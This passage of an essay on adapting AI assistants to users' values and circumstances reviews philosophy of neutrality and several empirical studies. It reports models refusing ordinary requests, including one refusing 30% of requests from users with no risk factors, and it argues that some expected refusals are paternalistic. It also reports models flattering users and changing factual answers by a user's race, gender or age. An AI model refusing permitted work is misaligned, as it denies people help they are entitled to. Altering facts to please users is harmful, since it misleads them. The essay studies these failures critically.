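*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts that AI cannot be fully neutral on political topics. It draws on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes eight ways to approximate it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) lists all eight, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and "neutrality through diversity". Refusal treats all users alike but helps none of them. Neutrality through diversity would let each assistant have its own outlook as long as people had a wide range of assistants to choose from. This is a serious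 alternative to personal alignment, but it works badly for anyone with an unusual combination of values, such as a devout socialist who wants to retire at forty.

Koppelman's criticism also applies to personal alignment, which assumes that people should live by their own values. Some people reject that assumption, so personal alignment is at most neutral among the values that users bring.

### The values that models express by default

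If default answers already reflected the full range of users' views, there would be less reason to adapt them to each user. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested whether alignment training narrows the range of views in a model's answers. They gave survey questions to models trained only to predict text and to versions of the same models after further training. They compared each model's spread of answers with the public's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two spreads match and grows as they diverge.

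On the opinion questions, the trained version was further from the public in every comparison. The distance for Google's Gemma rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan. For GPT-3, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42 for the United States. The American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart, so the trained Gemma model was twice as far from the American public as the Japanese public was.

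Training mostly concentrated the models' answers on fewer options, so this result doesn't show that Gemma's opinions are stranger to Americans than Japanese people's opinions are. If 60% of a public chooses one answer and 40% another, a model that always gives the first will score as distant even though it agrees with the majority. As evidence that models favour some groups' views, Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many models skewed towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. All these models are old now, and answers to a multiple-choice survey are a poor guide to what a model would say in a conversation about someone's father.

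Newer tests use full answers. One of them, OvertonBench, uses human judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model's answers represent, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). When Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced it in 2025, about 1,200 Americans judged eight models on 60 questions, and the average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that scores for covering many views were moderately negatively correlated with political neutrality. A model can therefore sound safe and centrist while leaving out what many people think.

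*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that such tests measure how much of a given set of views a model covers, but not which topics it omits. The omissions may matter most to Ana. An answer could weigh home help against part-time work evenly and never mention duty.

These results support the claim that giving everyone the same answer leaves out many people's views. They don't show that assistants favour careers over family. To find that out, researchers would have to study the advice models give on questions like Ana's when the prompt includes nothing about the user's values.

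### Should an assistant support better ways of life?

Perfectionists reject the demand for neutrality, holding that some ways of life are objectively better than others and that a government may support the better ones. Steven Wall, a perfectionist, sets out the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Raz feared that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". The support need not be coercive, since a state can subsidise the arts without forcing anyone to attend a concert. An assistant can also use gentle means, such as suggesting that a lonely user call a friend.

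A perfectionist can still think there are many good lives. Raz did, and Wall derives a limited principle of neutrality from the same idea. It holds that the state should support two ideals equally if both are available in a society, both have followers there, and reason cannot rank one above the other. Ana's life of care and another woman's life of work plausibly meet those conditions. A life spent on online slot machines does not, so a company that adopted Wall's principle could have its assistant discourage it.

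Neutralists often answer that favouring one ideal disrespects people who hold another. Wall replies that respecting people's ability to reason is different from respecting every conclusion they reach. A state that openly argues for a sound ideal engages its citizens' reason. Some neutralists want the state to respect citizens' reasonable conclusions as well, so much depends on how strictly they define "reasonable". If a user plans her career by horoscope, her outlook fails a strict test because she ignores evidence. It passes the lenient test that Wall attributes to Martha Nussbaum, which requires only an effort to find meaning or value in life. An assistant can avoid part of this dispute by telling her that horoscopes do not predict careers and then helping her towards the career she wants.

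The harder problem for perfectionism about assistants is that a company's staff would rank ways of life for users in many countries. Voters can end a subsidy for opera or repeal the laws Conly defends, but these users couldn't vote to change the company's ranking. Ronald Dworkin later wrote that people's ethical surroundings should arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people", and a handful of companies with similar views could make those surroundings much less varied. Still, Wall's principle explains better than strict neutrality why an assistant might treat the gambler differently from Ana. It suggests a short list of exceptions to neutrality, which the company should publish and its assistant should openly argue for.

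### Companies are not governments

Rawls developed his theory for states, which can fine and imprison people. In *Public Reason Revisited* he asked judges, officials and candidates for office to rely on reasons that all citizens could share, but he did not ask this of churches, universities or other associations. A Catholic publisher may sell Catholic advice, and by the same reasoning a religious organisation may offer an assistant that gives advice based on its faith.

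So the neutrality argument cannot rest directly on political philosophy. But a general-purpose assistant differs from the Catholic publisher, whose readers know what they are buying. The assistant is offered to people of every outlook, and they can seldom tell whose view of life shaped an answer. Fair dealing therefore supports a weaker demand, that the company either adapt the assistant to its users or tell them plainly what outlook it has. Lack of choice strengthens this demand, as it does with refusals, because someone who needs an assistant for work may have to use the one their employer chose.

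### Individuals, families and communities

Serving each user's values makes the individual the authority on how to live. Many traditions give that authority to parents, elders or clergy. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) rejected the related charge that his theory was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". Rudisill tests Rawls's position with what Mill called the Calvinistic theory, which holds that all human good consists in obedience. Someone who believes this and wants it for society as a whole cannot accept the supposedly shared values Rawls starts from.

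Personal alignment can go some way towards serving a person whose values aren't individualist. If Ana believes her family should decide together, her assistant can help her prepare to talk with them instead of drawing up a private list of pros and cons. If she defers to a priest, it can suggest that she ask him.

Personal alignment cannot satisfy everyone in her community, though. If the elders want no assistant to help members leave, and a member asks for that help, a personally aligned assistant follows the member's wishes. A community could run its own assistant, perhaps along the lines of *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which treats an organisation's policy, rather than an individual's values, as the view that a model should adopt. But if adults may choose whether to use the community's assistant, the individual still decides. If they may not, the community has a power over its members that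 liberals would deny it. The objection therefore succeeds in part, because personal alignment can be neutral about what people value but not about whether the individual or the community decides which values an assistant follows.

### Equal offers and unequal results

A company that offers to adapt its assistant to everyone might do it much better for some users than for others. Models adopt some values less easily than others, and their training data covers some ways of life far more than others. A secular American might get advice that fits their values well, while a user from a small religious minority gets advice based on a caricature of theirs.

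The company meets the standard of neutral aims but fails that of neutral effects, as everybody else would. The political theorist Alan Patten offers a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires institutions to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, but does not require each conception to win as many followers or be as easy to live by. For an assistant, this would mean adapting about as faithfully to the minority user's religion as to the American's secular outlook, whatever they then do with the advice.

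Companies could measure this. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, to examine whether models simulate the values of different countries equally well. Country is only a rough proxy for way of life, though, and national surveys barely capture the smallest communities. Serving those communities equally well might also be expensive. A company could reasonably spend less on refinements for a small group, but an assistant that gets a user's religion wrong should at least ask her about it rather than guess.

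### Three ways to be fair to people who disagree

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to deal with disagreement, one of which is adapting to the user. Later researchers have largely adopted their names for all three.

| Type | What Ana would get | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | The range of reasonable views on her question | Which views are reasonable |
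| Steerable pluralism | Advice that follows from a specified view, such as her own | Which views the assistant may adopt |
| Distributional pluralism | One view, chosen as often as people in a population hold it | Which population to match |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Showing all the reasonable answers would help Ana if she had not made up her mind. But it would also make responses long, and it can create a false balance by giving a weak view the same space as a strong one.

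Personal alignment is a form of steerable pluralism, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It works better for Ana once she has made her values clear. If the assistant relies on a broad label such as "Catholic daughter", it may stereotype her by assuming the label fully describes what she thinks.

Distributional pluralism is a poor way to give advice. If 30% of a population thought that Ana should resign, the model would advise her to resign in 30% of conversations, so the advice she got would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for other purposes, such as simulating how a population would answer a survey.

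Much of the work since 2024 has tried to produce or measure Overton pluralism. Modular Pluralism (2024) combined a main model with smaller ones that represented different communities, and used another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained a single small model to give several perspectives. PluralEval (2026), a benchmark, takes its range of opinions from real discussions among crowds and checks which of them a model's answers express.

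A model can raise its score on such tests by listing more and more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures:

Coverage = supported views that the model gives ÷ all supported views

Validity = supported views that the model gives ÷ all views that the model gives

Suppose people support five views on caring for a parent, and a model lists eight views, including four of those five. Its coverage is 80%, but its validity is only 50% because the other four have no support. Both figures depend on who drew up the five views and who judged them defensible, so anyone using these measures faces Koppelman's problem of deciding whether X belongs on the list.

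Tests of steering have a different weakness. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to see whether naming a country moved their answers towards that country's. A model could match a country's answers perfectly and still misjudge Ana, who may disagree with most of her compatriots. *Whose Alignment?* found, in one of the organisational settings it studied, that models with similarly accurate decisions could differ greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. In the same way, an assistant might advise Ana to take unpaid leave because it protects her career, when her own reason would be her father, and she would notice the difference only when the leave ran out.

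An assistant could combine the two approaches that suit advice. If it doesn't know Ana's values, it can describe two or three reasonable ways to see her situation and ask which is closest to her own. Once she answers, it can advise her from that view.

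## How much more useful is an assistant that fits its user?

Researchers can test the argument from helpfulness more directly than the other two. If it is right, people will get more from answers fitted to them than from the best answers designed for everyone. Researchers usually measure this by the win rate, which is how often people choose one response over another.

Many of these comparisons come from Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. They can also declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues based their simulated hybrid system on 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. They used these votes to estimate what people like in an answer and how much their tastes differ.

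### What people like in an answer

The estimates come from a choice model, a standard tool in economics for working out what people want from what they choose. It gives each answer a utility, a number that is higher the more a particular user likes the answer. Utility is a sum of six terms:

utility = style + type of model + model's own appeal − cost of inaccuracy + position + chance

| Term | What it covers | Does it differ between users? |
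|---|---|---|
| Style | Thirteen features of the answer, such as length, lists, tables, links, emoji, tone and hedging, each multiplied by a weight | Yes |
| Type of model | The model's benchmark score, how much text it can process at once, and whether it reasons at length before answering, each multiplied by a weight | Yes |
| Model's own appeal | One number for each of the 105 models, for lasting differences that the other terms miss | No |
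| Cost of inaccuracy | What an answer loses by scoring below 10 out of 10 for factual accuracy, multiplied by a weight | Yes |
| Position | A tiny advantage for the answer on the right of the screen | No |
| Chance | Everything the researchers could not observe | It varies at random |

A style weight combines the average user's weight, a shift for the particular question, and the user's own deviation from the average. A question that calls for a long explanation raises the weight on length for everybody, while Ana's preference for brevity lowers it only for her. The weight on accuracy cannot be negative, so the choice model assumes that nobody prefers mistakes. The accuracy scores came from another language model.

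Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. If two answers are otherwise identical, the average user picks one that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3 about 73% of the time, but picks one with a perfect score over a 7 only 57% of the time. An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

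People often disagree about whether a style feature is good or bad. The average user slightly favours an answer with a table, but 42% of users would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, as Ana does.

### Turning utility into a win rate

Suppose two answers to Ana differ only in that one sets out her pension figures in a table. For the average user on an average question, the table adds 0.16 to the answer's utility. If *d* is the difference in utility between two answers, the probability of choosing the better one is:

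probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here e is about 2.718. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 0.16 gives 54%. If Ana likes tables one standard deviation (0.78) more than average, the difference is 0.94 and she picks the answer with the table 72% of the time. For somebody who likes tables one standard deviation less than average, the difference is −0.62 and the probability is 35%. A company that looked only at the average would give everybody the table and disappoint a large minority.

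The formula works for one user and one pair of answers, but it doesn't convert an average gain in utility into an average win rate. Suppose a system adds nothing on half of all questions and 1.62 on the other half. Its average gain is 0.81, which the formula would convert to a win rate of 69%. The system actually wins 50% of the time on the first half and 83% on the second, or about 67% overall. The average is lower because each further gain in utility adds less to the probability of winning.

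### What knowing the user adds

Fradkin and colleagues used these estimates to simulate users with different tastes and predict how they would vote. The opponent was always Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average utility of the ten models they compared, so a company that wanted one model for everybody would choose it.

| What the system does | Predicted win rate | Average gain in utility |
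|---|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing only the question | 54% | 0.25 |
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing the question and the user's tastes | 65% | 0.81 |
| States the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt | 68% | 1.0 |
| States the tastes to six models and picks from their plain and adapted answers | 77% | 1.6 |

The results for stating tastes in the prompt come from a smaller test with 100 questions and 100 simulated users. Picking from ten models for a known user also won 65% of the time in that test, so the two methods can be compared fairly.

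Adding information about the user raises the average gain from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase that makes up 69% of the total gain. This share would be different if the system received the information about the user before the question. A system that used only the user's tastes, and so gave each person one model for every question, would get 30% of the total gain.

Real companies have to learn people's tastes. In the simulation, a system showed each user two answers at a time and updated its estimate of their tastes after every choice. After ten rounds, it had closed 29% of the gap between knowing only the question and knowing the user's tastes exactly. After forty, it had closed 58% and the win rate had reached 60%.

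Part of the benefit of picking from ten answers comes simply from having more to pick from, since a model answers the same question differently each time. When the system picked from ten answers by Gemini alone, it still won 61% of the time with a known user. Picking also requires generating nine answers that nobody reads. Stating the user's tastes in the prompt takes much less computation because it requires only one answer. It also helped only the intended user. By the average user's tastes, the adapted answers won 49% of the time against ordinary ones, so the adaptation had not simply made Gemini better overall.

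### How far to trust these figures

Nobody voted on the adapted answers. They were scored with the same estimates used to set the simulated users' tastes, so the 68% is only as reliable as those estimates. The instructions were also entirely about style. For example, one simulated user's prompt asked for a short answer with measured claims and no links or emoji.

Links alone account for 42% of the gain from stating tastes in Gemini's prompt, and the choice model credits responses for links even if the links don't work. If links were worth nothing to anyone, stating tastes in the prompt would win 61% of the time instead of 68%, and the combined method 71% instead of 77%. Arena's voters are also volunteers whose tastes may be unusual, and the models are now well behind the best. Fradkin and colleagues put more weight on their method than on the exact figures.

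More seriously, the estimates don't follow individual voters from one question to the next. If Ana wanted a table in an answer about her pension but hated one in a letter to her brother, the method could partly count her as two people with different tastes. The simulated users keep the same tastes from question to question, so learning about them may be more valuable than learning about real users.

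Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, took 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an older set of Arena data, ranked the models by each person's votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, which change after every vote. It was 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry method, which fits a strength for each model to all of a person's votes at once, with 57% of users below 0.1.

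The study concludes that a single leaderboard is misleading for most people, which goes further than the evidence allows. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, and the average person in the sample had asked only 59 questions. Rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everybody had the same tastes. The study tests whether the correlations differ from zero, but the useful comparison is with the correlations that people with the same tastes would produce from equally few votes. The large gap between the results of two methods applied to the same votes also suggests a lot of noise.

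Some of the disagreement is probably real, though. A program given people's usual topics and writing style predicted the rankings of 18 held-back users with less error than the average ranking did, 35% less for Elo ratings and 12% less for Bradley-Terry. These figures somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, because Gârbacea and colleagues used the same 18 people to choose its design.

Tests of personalised models on the people they were built for have found smaller benefits than the simulation. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four unnamed versions of the open model Llama. Participants picked their favourite first answer as follows:

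| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the participant | 31.8% |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary | 22.0% |
| Described the participant in the prompt | 17.7% |

The estimated odds imply that the individually tuned model would beat the pooled one in about 53% of direct comparisons. The prices participants said they would pay to subscribe to the two models differed by ten cents a week. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from training on a varied group of people. However, the ratings were two years old and the tuned models were small, so a company with recent data on its users might do better.

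The model with a description of the user in its prompt did worse than the ordinary one, although stating the user's tastes in the prompt worked best in the simulation. Two differences probably explain much of this. The PRISM-X prompts described who the participants were, sometimes with a summary of their past preferences, while the simulated prompts gave direct instructions based on perfectly known tastes. The PRISM-X prompts also led to shorter answers, and Kirk and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two models to length.

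In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people likewise rated the personalised assistants as clearly more tailored to them, but no more useful, competent or appropriate than the plain one. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in every group, so people seem to have come to think better of the assistant through using it.

### Matching the user's personality and opinions

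An assistant could also fit its user by having a similar personality or similar views. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested both with 1,000 people in the UK. Participants first answered questions about how extroverted they were and what they thought of a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich or animal research. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had randomly assigned to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

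People preferred an assistant that agreed with them. When its position was one standard deviation closer to their own, they rated it 0.22 standard deviations higher on trust, 0.19 on competence and 0.16 on satisfaction. These effects are modest. Matching its personality to theirs did not help; the estimated effects were slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.07, mainly because introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. Introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner.

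Participants also found the assistant more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Someone who wants to test an idea may therefore get more from the assistant they rate lower.

Sharing a user's opinions is different from serving their values. An assistant can plan around Ana's belief that a daughter owes her father care without claiming to hold that belief, and it can tell her that she is wrong about what the benefits office will pay. The experiment shows that people like agreement, but not that they get better help from an assistant that reasons from their own priorities, which is the benefit claimed for personal alignment.

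### Being chosen and doing good

People vote on Arena moments after reading the answers. That is often good enough for judging style, because Ana knows better than anyone whether six paragraphs annoy her. But the value of advice about whether to resign depends on what happens to her savings and her father over several years, which she can't know when she picks an answer.

Accuracy influences votes less than one might hope, even when people could check the facts. For the average user, one standard deviation of extra length matters slightly more than an increase in accuracy from 7 to a perfect 10. A system that maximised each user's estimated utility would ignore accuracy for the 16% who seem to give it no weight. People's ratings in PRISM-X also rose with flattery, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. A developer can therefore raise the win rate without improving the advice.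 It makes more sense to hold accuracy to a shared standard and adapt length and format to each user, because the best length and format depend mostly on what the user likes.

Studies of advice confirm that people can value an assistant without gaining much from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about subjects such as their health, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were much the same in all three groups.

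*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined personalisation as a secondary question in trials with 3,532 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, giving the assistant access to earlier chats had no effect on how appealing people found it or on their social and emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see the assistant as a friend.

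The argument from helpfulness is therefore strongest for style, which is also the least controversial thing to adapt. Its support for adapting to values is much weaker, because the largest estimates do not measure values. Suppose one answer starts from Ana's sense of duty and another leaves it out. If both came from the same model and matched in accuracy and the thirteen style features, the choice model would predict that she likes them equally. Serving people's values could therefore have a large benefit that these figures do not capture.

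### Does a better fit produce better work?

The best evidence on results comes from advertising. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people in the United States each spend 40 minutes making online adverts for a think tank with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. They measured each person on five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, and randomly gave the agent high or low levels of the same traits. A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 adverts, so the results don't rely on users rating their own assistant.

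Some combinations clearly hurt the work. The three largest effects were all negative:

| Person | Agent | Effect on advert quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

Other combinations helped. Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted agent, and conscientious people with a conscientious one. But matching like with like doesn't explain all the results, since open-minded people also wrote better text with a conscientious agent.

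In the three worst combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. This may partly explain the poor results, and it is a reason not to treat compliance as usefulness. A conscientious person might enjoy working with an agreeable agent and still produce a worse advert.

Higher-rated adverts also performed better outside the experiment. Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the adverts on the social network X, where people saw them nearly 5 million times. Adverts with text rated one standard deviation higher got 7.0% more clicks per appearance, and those with images rated one standard deviation higher cost 3.9% less per click. These are associations between quality and performance, so they do not directly show that a well-matched agent brings in more customers.

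The experiment also did not compare giving each person the agent predicted to suit them with giving everyone the single best agent. It shows that the wrong character can make the work worse, but not how much a company would gain by choosing a character for each user. Assistants that treat everyone alike can already help a great deal. Ju and Aral cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which chatbots cut the time for mid-level writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and they note that such experiments have generally given all participants the same tool.

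Advice on a decision like Ana's is harder to test than an advert, because no outside rater can say whether she was right to put her father first. A fair trial would give some people an assistant that works from their own values and others the best standard assistant. Both groups would then have to live with their decisions long enough to judge them.

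## Is adapting to a user's circumstances different from adapting to their values?

A value-adapted assistant would have to outperform the best standard assistant, which could also give different users different advice. The standard assistant could ask Ana about her mortgage, her brother and her right to unpaid leave, and plan around all three. But it would still rank her options by the same values it uses for everyone else.

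### Means and ends

Circumstances change which means serve an end, while values change which ends count and how much. A simple formula separates the two:

worth of an option = sum, over all ends, of (weight of the end × how well the option serves it)

Circumstances determine how well each option serves each goal, and values determine how much weight each goal gets. Suppose only two goals matter to Ana, her father's comfort and her own financial security. Resigning scores 9 out of 10 for comfort and 2 for security. Unpaid leave scores 6 for comfort, because it runs out after a few months, and 7 for security.

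| What the assistant takes into account | Resigning | Unpaid leave |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends weigh 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Comfort weighs 0.8 and security 0.2, because Ana puts her father first | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| The same weights, but her brother will take over when the leave ends, so leave scores 8 for comfort | 7.6 | 7.8 |

Ana's values reverse the recommendation, and a fact about her brother then reverses it again.

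Someone who opposes adapting to users' values can still welcome adapting to their circumstances. The opponent objects only to letting each user decide how much each consideration counts. A doctor who asks every patient about allergies follows one rule and writes different prescriptions. In the same way, an assistant can apply a shared standard and give a tenant and a homeowner different advice.

The argument from autonomy requires that users set the values an assistant uses to weigh their options. Otherwise, an assistant could know everything about a user's circumstances and still weigh her options by its developer's priorities. Knowing more about her would then only help it steer her towards goals she doesn't share.

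The formula is a simplification, because some commitments rule options out instead of adding weight. If Ana has promised her father that he will never live in a care home, a lower price does not make a care home more attractive to her.

### Advice that is safe for one user and unsafe for another

Health advice gives the clearest evidence that circumstances matter. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 of the health conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. A language model scored each of these conversations for safety from 1 to 7, once without that information and once with it.

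The model rated 29.3% of the conversations as high-risk (3 or below) without the information and 44.9% with it. About one in four of those it had rated safe without the information became high-risk. In one of them, ChatGPT recommended heavy weight training to someone who wanted toned muscles. The score fell from 6 to 1 when the model was given the person's history of surgery on the small intestine, because the exercises could cause a hernia. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country.

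These scores are a model's estimates of risk rather than records of harm. In the second round, the researchers also told the judge to look for ways each part of the user's profile added risk, which may have made it more likely to find some. But cases like the hernia are hard to dismiss, and in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually already mentioned the danger. ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content to such details without adding a warning.

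Users cannot easily solve this by explaining themselves better. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on common questions about health and money. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users, and a model judged how safe the answers were for each. Answers that scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user scored 3 for the most vulnerable users.

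When the researchers included up to five facts about the user in the question, the score for vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that knew nothing about them. For health questions, ordinary people said they would mention nearly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so the gap probably doesn't come from users mentioning the wrong things. An assistant that asked a follow-up question might do better, but the study tested only single replies.

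An assistant can act on a user's health disclosures without taking a position on how to live, since almost everyone wants to avoid an injury such as a hernia. But this reduces the user's privacy, because the assistant has to keep and read those disclosures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device or expire.

However, knowing about a risk does not settle what to do about it. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models with 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record. They paired the profiles with requests that would be harmless from most people, and counted a response as safe only if the model refused. On average, the models refused 18.6% of the time.

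The researchers treat this as a serious failure, but some of the refusals they wanted would be hard to defend. One of their users has depression and asks to buy the ingredients for a margarita. A warning about alcohol and depression would leave the decision with that person, whereas a refusal would impose the developer's view of which risks are worth taking. Another user has a conviction for arson and asks how to start a fire quickly. Refusing would protect other people, so it isn't paternalistic, but it treats an old offence as evidence of a present plan. Refusal is much easier to justify when someone with depression asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous.

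A model that refuses more for risky profiles can also be too cautious with other users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, refusing 64% of these requests, but it also refused 30% of requests from users whose profiles contained no such condition or record.

### Details that have no bearing on the answer

An assistant that knows a lot about its user can also mention personal details when they are irrelevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile and questions with the same answer for everyone. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then added that he might appreciate the comparison with crime statistics. A student who asked what a balance sheet shows got an explanation and a suggestion to try her college's counselling service.

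A model judge scored such answers from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no needless personal references. With a profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7.

The police officer lost a few seconds at most, but profiles also caused harm that users would find harder to notice. Accuracy on standard maths and knowledge questions fell by up to 4.3%. When users asked for ways to earn extra income, the models steered young people towards online surveys and women towards selling crafts, and tended to leave out consulting for people in poor health. Health can limit what work somebody can do, but it is a poor reason to leave out desk work, and a user's gender is no reason to suggest selling crafts.

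Wang and colleagues then told the models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile at all. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless references from 16 to 91, but it did much less to restore missing options. GPT-5.4-mini had included 87% of the options useful to a user when it had no profile, but only 39% when it had a profile and memories of past chats. The instruction raised this only to 45%. Missing options are harder for users to deal with than a pointless remark about police work, because users can't ask about options they never saw.

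### Why factual claims should not vary with the user

Ana needs accurate information whatever her values are. She is a devoted daughter and would like to hear that she qualifies for a carer's benefit. If an assistant tells her this to please her when it isn't true, she will plan badly by her own standards. The argument for serving her values is therefore also a reason not to distort the facts to suit them.

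An assistant can choose which facts to mention and how much detail to give. Some questions also have different correct answers for different people. The answer to "How much leave can I take?" depends on the user's country, but a statement of what a particular country's law allows is true or false for everyone. Similarly, an assistant can describe Christian teaching about death to a Christian without asserting that it is true, and it should give the same description to an atheist who asks the same question.

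Models do not reliably keep to this. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking. For example, some questions asked whether the user qualified for an American government benefit and gave all the relevant details. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. On politically charged facts, they were more likely to give conservative-leaning answers to older users and liberal-leaning answers to younger ones.

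The study counted any statistically significant difference, however small, and its medical and legal questions were the ones each model was least certain about. An ordinary user would therefore get a different answer less often than these figures suggest. But it is still a mistake for a model to give even slightly different medical advice based on ethnicity when the symptoms call for the same advice.

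Researchers explain such errors in different ways. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models sometimes give answers that match the user's history instead of the truth, and attributes this to overlap between the model's internal representations of the user and of the facts. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that Llama 3.3's internal knowledge stayed stable when users stated different identities, though its answers changed. On this account, the error arises when the model produces its answer.

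The paper proposes removing identity details that don't matter, working out the content of the answer, and only then adapting the presentation. This would work well for the question about GDP. For health advice, the system would first have to recognise which details matter, since removing the mention of intestinal surgery would lead it to recommend the dangerous exercises again.

### Cases where the line blurs

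One way to classify a detail about a user is to ask whether people with opposite values would agree on how it should change the advice. If they would, the detail counts as a circumstance. Several common details count as circumstances for some questions but not for others.

*PSG-Agent* (2025), a design for safety checks on AI agents, lists risk tolerance alongside profession and health status as something that can make the same behaviour safe for one user and unsafe for another. But risk tolerance covers both how large a loss Ana could absorb, which an assistant can calculate from her savings and her mortgage, and how much risk she is willing to take for her father's sake. The assistant can't calculate the second, because two people with identical bank accounts may reasonably disagree about it.

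Religious diets look like circumstances when someone is booking dinner. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) uses 3,249 requests to test whether assistants notice when a stored fact makes an ordinary request unsuitable. In one, the user wants a seafood restaurant for an outing with a friend who is allergic to shellfish. The paper's category of personal constraints covers health conditions, accessibility needs and personal values. This grouping makes sense for restaurants, because an assistant can treat a halal diet exactly like an allergy, and an opponent of value adaptation has no reason to object.

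A religious rule differs from a shellfish allergy when the user asks about the rule itself, because the user then has to decide how much it matters to them. Suppose a Muslim with diabetes asks whether to fast during Ramadan. The danger to his health is a circumstance, and Islam's exemption for people who are too ill to fast is a fact about the religion. How much the fast matters to him is a value, and he may want to fast as far as his doctor considers safe.

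Some adaptations to disability likewise depend only on a user's circumstances, while others also depend on her values. A wheelchair user needs a café without steps, whatever else she cares about. But some deaf people want a cochlear implant, while others see themselves as members of a community with its own language and do not want one. An assistant can't tell from a hearing test which advice would suit them.

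The law where a user lives determines what she can do and what consequences she will face, so an assistant should take it into account without assuming that she agrees with it. Someone who asks about divorce in a country that makes divorce difficult needs to know the rules, and she may well think they are unjust.

### Guessing values from facts

An assistant may infer people's values from facts about them, because the facts are easier to collect. If Ana goes to church every week, an assistant might assume that she believes in a daughter's duty to her father, but she could just as easily believe that her brother should do his share.

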